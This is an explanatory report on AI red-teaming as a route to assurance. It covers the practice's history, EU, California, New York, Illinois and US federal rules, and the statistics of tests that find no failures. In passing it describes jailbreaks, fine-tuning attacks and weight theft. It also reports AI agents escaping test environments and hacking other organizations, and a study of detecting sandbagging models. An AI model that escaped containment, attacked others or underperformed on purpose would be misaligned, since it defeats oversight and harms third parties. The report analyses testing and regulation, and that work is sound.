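# Can mandatory red-teaming assure the security of AI systems? Evidence, skills and third-party capacity

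## What is AI red-teaming, and what would count as assurance?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find its failures before a real adversary does. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public or other AI models. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, run such tests, and some laws now require them. Several laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Regulators and customers hope red-teaming will provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim about the system, to a stated standard of evidence. How much assurance a test can provide depends on what the testers attacked and how the claim is worded.

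### From war games to chatbots

In military red-teaming, a commander assigns some of the army's own people to think and act as the enemy, to test a plan before it is used in war. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the color scheme to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on testers' mental health, ties it instead to the Soviet Union, which the red side played in American simulations during the Cold War.

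Red-teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams against classified systems. An official definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, describes a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organization's cybersecurity. A red team in this sense imitates a specific adversary with specific means and aims.

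Language models broadened the meaning of "red-teaming". Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018 to look for traditional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work then spread to hate speech, gender stereotypes and replies to users in distress. The team's testers now also act as ordinary users who run into failures by accident. The public got its idea of red-teaming largely from DEF CON, a hacker conference where thousands of people signed up in August 2023 to test eight language models. They tried to get the models to answer math problems wrongly or reveal a fake credit card number. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later remarked that this kind of prompting is more like stress-testing software than breaking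 into it.

So the range of harms grew while the usual method narrowed to typing prompts. People also now often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "elicitation", the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. The two are worth distinguishing because elicitation measures how much dangerous help a model could give, while red-teaming tests whether an attacker can actually get that help.

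### What a red team may attack

Most public discussion concerns a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals or a filter on inputs and outputs. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a crime and keep trying after it refuses. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed under a given scoring rule. This figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as an attempt. An attempt may be a single prompt or a campaign, which is a tester or team's full series of probes, each building on earlier ones, counted as one trial.

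A red team can also attack the product or agent built around the model, including its databases, connections to other services and permission to act for the user. Microsoft's testers examined a video-processing application and found that it relied on an outdated media component, through which an attacker might have reached internal resources. Because the flaw was in ordinary software, prompting the model would not have revealed it.

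A red team can also target the company systems that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The team plays an intruder trying to copy the weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's controls. CSET noted that Google's published account of its own red-teaming includes such attempts.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that real attackers ignore these divisions and go for the weakest link, but testers tend to stay on their own side. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for or exploiting conventional software flaws. A developer who announces that a model "has been red-teamed" has therefore usually told the public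 about its safeguards and little about the servers. The testers' level of access also matters, because with black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, while with white-box access they also see the model's internals.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests, bug bounties and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every model. This makes models easy to compare, but it also determines in advance which harms are tested. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that attackers, human or automated, who work within the set cannot find harms it omits. In a current open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Gaikwad found harms that surfaced in non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed. Microsoft's team, by contrast, found that its Phi-3.5 models' refusals carried over surprisingly well from English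 to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Neither result could have been known without testing the other languages. Red-teamers are free to run such tests and follow up unexpected findings, but this freedom makes their results hard to compare between teams.

Penetration testing is closer to red-teaming. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes it as security testing in which authorized evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. The same glossary defines red-teaming as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behavior that serves to improve the defense. Roughly, a penetration tester looks for ways into a particular system, whereas a red team looks for ways to achieve a particular adversary's goals. A bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, is less structured than either. It can attract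 people the company wouldn't have thought to hire. But nobody assigns them parts of the system to test, so a month without reports may mean that the system is sound or that outsiders lost interest.

An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, and it may or may not include red-teaming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and that they examine its information security and internal decision-making as well as its products. A third-party evaluator, meaning a tester outside the developer and not under its control, can red-team a model without conducting an audit. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from the older security literature that people may share less about possible weaknesses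 if a red-team exercise is treated as an audit.

### Finding a flaw and certifying that none exists

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold, and adds that assurance is typically relative to specific claims. "A skilled team with black-box access and 200 hours cannot get usable help with this crime" is specific enough to test, while "this model is safe" is not. Developers may gather such testable claims into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, supported by red-team results and other kinds of evidence.

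Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge that neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

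Red-teaming cannot prove that nobody can get a certain kind of help from a model. One successful attack disproves the claim, but even a thousand failed attacks don't rule out success by methods the team did not think of, by attackers with more time or skill, or after the developer changes the model. Such an absolute claim may never hold for a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They conclude that defenders should aim to make a successful attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. A red team can help measure those resources in hours, skill and money.

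When a test of an AI model finds no failure, the safeguards may be strong or the testers may be weak. Laboratories in other fields deal with this problem by using a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, which shows whether the test would detect it. An unguarded version of the model could serve as this control, and CSET (2025) suggests that testers of safeguards should perhaps always work on one too. If they cannot get the forbidden help from the unguarded version, their failure to get it from the guarded one is no evidence that the safeguards work. Even with this check, statistics are needed to work out how much confidence a given number of failed attacks justifies.

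Public debate often overlooks these limits. Red-teaming yields an indicator of a model's potential to fail, CSET writes, but people often treat that indicator as a guarantee. When a company says it will red-team a model for safety, it means that it will try to measure how safe the model is, but its audience hears that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET prefers to treat the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, similarly cautions in its memo *AI Red Teaming* (2024) that after testers have finished and engineers have fixed what they found, a system is not generically "safe" but "safer" in the risk areas investigated. MITRE still urged the next administration, in the same memo, to mandate independent red-teaming of high-risk AI systems before federal agencies acquired them.

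### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticized AI red-teaming as security theater in 2024. They were responding to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They thought this definition was too vague to base rules on because it didn't specify who should take part besides the developers, what resources the testers should have, or what should happen to their findings.

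To see what "red-teaming" meant in practice, the reviewers examined six publicly reported exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON), 104 research papers, and public comments to NIST. They found almost no settled practice. Crowdworkers and DEF CON attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. Some testers, short of time, kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so they may not have tried harder ones. Examples of harmful behavior were published for only half of the exercises, and a full account of the cost for none. The research papers concentrated on harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms of this kind, while 19 dealt only with harms that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context,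 such as leaks of private data.

All six exercises turned up problematic behavior, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. A developer may reasonably fix a flaw and then release the model, but outsiders often could not tell whether the fix had worked.

Feffer and colleagues wrote that appeals to red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk" verge on security theater. But in all six of their cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they called the evaluations done so far "necessary but perhaps insufficient" tests of safety. They acknowledged that they could see only what companies had chosen to disclose. Their cases stop at 2023, so the details describe an early stage of the practice.

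Three of the five later joined Sinha and colleagues (2025) in arguing that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming and adopt its written rules of engagement, explicit models of the adversary and formal procedures for disclosing flaws. Opponents fear that this would force the wrong structure on a young field, because AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers make no such distinction. This reply is persuasive for products and company servers, but less so for safeguards, where a flaw often has no patch and testers may disagree about whether an output is harmful.

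By 2026, the mainstream scientific view was close to that of Feffer and colleagues, in both what they conceded and what they criticized. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, says that red teams have an advantage over benchmarks because they can adapt their attacks to the system and search for its worst behavior. But it warns that red teams may miss important classes of risk, and that a failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Results can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model, and some researchers doubt that the method is reliable and reproducible.

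Five months later, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that human experts and attack algorithms could consistently extract harmful behavior from frontier systems, although developers had made this much harder. They call red-teaming a pillar of modern risk assessment. But they report that current methods cannot yet put a numerical bound on how likely a frontier AI system is to fail, which is the stronger kind of assurance that engineers can give about jet engines and nuclear reactors.

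## Which laws require red-teaming?

The European Union's AI Act requires AI developers to attack their own models and, when regulators ask for access, to let others attack them. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire auditors. California and New York require developers only to publish what testing they have done, and the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

| Command | Rule | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
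|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Applicable since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Let others test | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models, on the Commission's request | Enforceable since August 2026 | Same |
| Be audited | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
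| Disclose | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Disclose | New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | In force from January 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| None (voluntary) | EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Published July 2025 | None of its own |
| None (voluntary) | US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Signed June 2026 | None |

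### The European duty to test

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate any general-purpose model with systemic risk, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). Providers are roughly the companies that put a model on the EU market under their own name. Systemic risk is a danger that is specific to highly capable models and could spread widely, damaging public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

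Regulators presume that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to keep the duty focused on the most advanced ones. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

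Article 55 does not specify most details of how red-teaming must be done. It does not say who must attack the model, so a company may use its own staff. It sets no minimum number of hours or attempts, and no attack success rate above which the company must withhold the model. A separate clause requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the company is the first to judge whether it has done enough.

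### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET called its safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying with Article 55.

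Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, signatories test whether their safeguards work "under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker trains the model further to weaken its refusals. The more a company's case for release relies on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing must be. A company that can show its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon may test the refusals lightly, but it must attack a filter thoroughly if only that filter prevents a more capable model from helping. The company must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguard and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Appendix 3.2 requires the testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people the company expects to misuse the model.

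Signatories go through this full process before they put a model on the market and again when certain changes occur. In between, they may use lighter checks, such as automated tests, that do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have adequate access and time, and their work must meet the same standards as the internal work. But the appendix doesn't specify that they must try to break the safeguards, and "model evaluation" in the Code covers a range of methods. A company could conceivably hire outsiders to measure what the model can do and leave the jailbreaking to its own staff.

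There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has no reason to think unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It also must not create a materially different risk scenario or have any known feature that would make it materially more dangerous. A new flagship will rarely qualify, because companies build flagships to score higher, but a smaller and cheaper version might. The reference model may have reached the market before the Code existed, so outsiders may never have tested either model.

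The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It may still release the model, so the commitment to outside testing weakens whenever qualified evaluators are scarce.

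Appendix 4 concerns the theft of model weights. Signatories keep a register of every stored copy, encrypt the weights, and limit which employees can access them. Appendix 4.5 extends red-teaming to the company's own security. This goes beyond the wording of Article 55, which requires adversarial testing of the model but only an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the company's infrastructure.

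### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company for neglecting Article 55, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on August 2, 2026. The current text of the Act (European Commission, *Article 101*) allows it to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

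The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing and may order the provider to switch off logging of their activity. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Commission can use these powers when it sees a need, but no rule obliges it to test every frontier model before release.

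The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left Articles 55, 92 and 101 unchanged. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. Signing the Code gives a company a recognized way to argue that it has met its duty, but the Commission can still disagree.

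The same amendments contain a ban that makes red-teaming prudent, though it doesn't require it. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system was not built to generate such material but foreseeably could, the provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account. A provider would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate if nobody had tried to bypass them.

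The Commission first used its new powers in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that it had written to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the smaller set of requests covered model security and independent external evaluation, and the larger set covered copyright and training data. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, after each disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

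These cases may depend on when the Act starts to apply. Article 2(8), reproduced in a marked-up copy of the Act by Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a company that keeps its most powerful model for internal use may have no duty under Article 55 to red-team it.

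### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California law with others that rely on developers' own documents and reports.

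The statute does not prescribe red-teaming as the method of assessment, but a large developer must follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The developer must therefore red-team each new model if it has promised to do so in its framework, but not if it has described some other way of assessing risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same computing threshold. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).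 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

Large developers in New York will have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that hired none could apparently comply by saying so. Publication may embarrass the developer in front of customers or investors, but it doesn't oblige the developer to give outside evaluators access.

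The New York act signed in December 2025 also required an annual audit, and some accounts describe the state as requiring one. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* described the requirement but warned that planned amendments might remove it. They did, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Reports that New York kept a one-time audit are also hard to reconcile with MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), which lists third-party audits among the provisions the final act omits.

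### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

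The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. According to a summary of the law by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

An audit of this kind need not include any attack on the model. Suppose a developer's framework requires its own staff to spend two weeks trying to jailbreak each new model, and a senior executive to then review the results. The auditor can read the test logs, interview the staff and confirm that the executive signed off, all without sending the model a prompt. The developer would pass even if its staff were poor at jailbreaking, because they had followed the framework.

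The audit could still catch failures that disclosure alone would miss, such as a developer skipping a promised test, cutting it short, or releasing a model whose results exceeded the company's own limits. According to the bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a framework must also address third-party evaluations and the risks of internal use, so a developer will at least have to take a public position on both. Whether an outsider red-teams the model will depend largely on that position.

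### Voluntary testing at the federal level

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their red-team results to the federal government, but it set no minimum standard for the testing. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Trump signed a different order, number 14409, on June 2, 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which developers engage with the government before widely releasing a frontier model. Officials use a classified benchmarking process to judge whether a model's hacking abilities qualify it as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with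 AI Developers* (2026). The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. The order set a deadline of August 1, 2026 for the scheme's framework, and officials finalized it that month.

The Next Web pointed out that a developer can decline without penalty. The order also rules out reading its provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even when a developer takes part, the benchmarking measures how well the model can hack, which is closer to elicitation than to red-teaming.

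The government also tests models under agreements between individual developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give government testers access to major new models before and after public release. They are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to demand a model from a developer that hasn't signed or to stop a release because of what its testers find.

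### How much is compulsory now

As of December 2026, these EU and US rules expressly require red-teaming of frontier models only from companies that provide systemic-risk models on the EU market. That is about 5 to 15 companies, if the Code's drafters were right about the scope. They must attack their models and document the results, but they may do all of it in-house. Companies that signed the Code have also committed to outside evaluation, with the exceptions described above, and to red-teaming of their security.

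Of the three US state laws, only California's is already in force, and it holds large developers to whatever testing they have promised. New York's law takes effect in 2027 and Illinois's audits begin in 2028, but neither will expressly require developers to attack a model. The European duty, however, also applies to American companies that sell in Europe. The Code's drafters named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of those it covers, so American users of these models may well benefit from testing that only European law required.

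## What does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

A red-team test that finds no failures can show that failures are uncommon under the conditions of the test. How low a failure rate it can support depends mainly on the number of independent trials. Five hundred trials without a failure make a failure rate of 1 in 100 very unlikely, but they are almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. A few attempts by a skilled team can provide as much evidence as thousands of automated prompts, provided someone has checked that the team usually breaks weak systems and usually fails against strong ones.

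### The arithmetic of zero failures

Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to a fraction p of all requests of some kind, and a tester picks requests of that kind independently and at random. Each request has a 1 − p chance of getting no harmful help, so the chance that n requests all get none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100, all 520 prompts will produce no failures only about 0.5% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, this will happen 59% of the time, and if it is 1 in 10,000, 95% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore almost rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but not the lower rates.

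The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate, p. The limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.57% for 520 prompts, or about 1 in 174. Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit because testers who always calculate it this way will get a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n, which here gives 0.58%.

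The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 such patients and no deaths can claim only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

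Whether a limit of 0.57% is reassuring depends on how many people use the model. If users sent a million requests of this kind a day, a model at the limit would give about 5,700 harmful replies daily.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a regulator how much the test should raise their confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result would be under two rival hypotheses. Kaur works at a security firm, APIsec, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to check.

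Kaur compares a riskier model with harm rate p and a safer one with half that rate, because developers' safety reports most often claim a reduction of about half. If n tests find no harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence for either model, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence for the safer one.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the riskier model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the safer model 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should still give the riskier one a 44% chance. If p is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person's estimate should drop from 50% to 7%. Passing all 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence about a common failure but very weak evidence about a rare one, because a rare failure would probably not have appeared in the test.

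Kaur calculates how many clean, independent prompts a tester needs for different strengths of evidence:

| Harm rate of the riskier model | To halve the odds that the model is the riskier one | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold | To keep the chance that the riskier model passes below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
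| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur assumes that a test could feasibly include at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers would need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has good estimates.

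Distinguishing a model from one that causes harm half as often is demanding. If the safer model never caused harm, a tester would need only about half as many prompts. But small tests would still be unreliable, because a riskier model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 520 prompts more often than not.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that controls aircraft. They considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. Removing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement did not help much, because finding the last few bugs would also take far too long.

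Kaur also argues that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one. This is true for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 520 prompts, but it is easily misread. The riskier model would produce about five failures on average and the safer model about 2.6, so even one failure suggests that the tested model is the safer one, though less strongly than no failures would. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure suggests that it is the riskier one, and this is stronger evidence than finding no failures.

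### How much evidence is enough

How strong the evidence for a decision must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do L times as much harm as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If we count the harm of a needless delay as 1, the expected harm of release is L times the probability that the model is unsafe, and the expected harm of delay is the probability that it is acceptable. Release has the lower expected harm only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to L.

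A clean test result multiplies the prior odds that the system is dangerous by the likelihood ratio. If a missed danger is L times as bad as a delay, the ratio must be no larger than 1/(L × prior odds) to justify going ahead. A regulator who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 1/100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

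Both inputs are open to dispute. If the regulator had initially put the chance that the model was unsafe at only 10%, 478 prompts would be enough at a rate of 1 in 100. A developer in a hurry has a reason to favor the lower number. Choosing a neutral prior doesn't remove the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations. The paper recommends being candid about existing beliefs rather than making a show of caution. Kaur would have developers publish the prior odds and the cost ratio alongside the result, so that others could substitute their own.

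### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

These calculations suit an automated test whose prompts the tester chose beforehand. A skilled attacker adapts to each refusal, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 probes. A second trial requires a different tester to start from the beginning, with no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favor by counting every probe as a separate trial.

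The value of a failed red-team campaign as evidence depends on how often the same team would break an unsafe system and how often it would break an acceptable one. A very good team might occasionally break even an acceptable system, or the scoring rule might count a trivial lapse as a success.

Suppose the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable (90% against 10%). Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds that the system is acceptable. An automated test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Two independent failed campaigns multiply the odds by 81, and three by 729.

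Now suppose the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. It fails against 10% and 15% of them, respectively, so a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. Five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one by the more discriminating team. If the team broke both kinds of system equally often, its failures would provide no evidence. A red team's rare failures are therefore not necessarily reassuring, even if it breaks nearly every model it tests.

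Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the method and did not measure them on a real team. But ranking models by a single rate has misled people in practice. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts and found that Grok 4.20 was better than Claude Opus 4.7 at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, although Grok refused only about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished between the two kinds of request.

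### Positive controls

Measuring how often a team breaks unsafe systems requires testing it on positive controls, which are systems known to be unsafe. If the team breaks a control in ten campaigns out of ten, the 95% lower limit on its true success rate is only 74%. With 74% in place of 90% in the example above, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of about 3.5 instead of nine. The team would need 29 successes in a row to establish a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence level.

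Success against an unguarded control model does not show that testers can break a safeguard, because the model has none. A guarded model with a weakness that the organizers know about and the testers don't is better for this. Measuring how often the team breaks acceptable systems is even harder, because somebody must first establish that a system is acceptable. Where this isn't possible, Kaur suggests assuming the highest plausible rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

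*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how much work it takes to estimate a red team's detection rate. The researchers prepared ten models to test whether another team could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The exercise revealed weaknesses in the detection methods. But the researchers could not estimate a detection rate, because they had only ten models and one team of detectors, and could not repeat a blinded test on the same people.

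Automated tests are easier to calibrate. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open-weight models on medical advice containing known shares of subtly harmful material, then checked whether an automated test detected the change. Kaplan also compared each model with itself, which should show no difference, and stated how large a change the test could have missed. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

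Developers rarely publish figures of this kind. According to Kaur, they routinely build reference models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeeded against those models. Kaur also reviewed nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in all nine reports gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. The reports date from 2023 to May 2025, so newer ones may be better.

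### What counts as a success

When a red team finds nothing, the attack success rate is zero, and like any success rate, it depends on how successes are counted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can show that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger, only if the rates refer to comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately.

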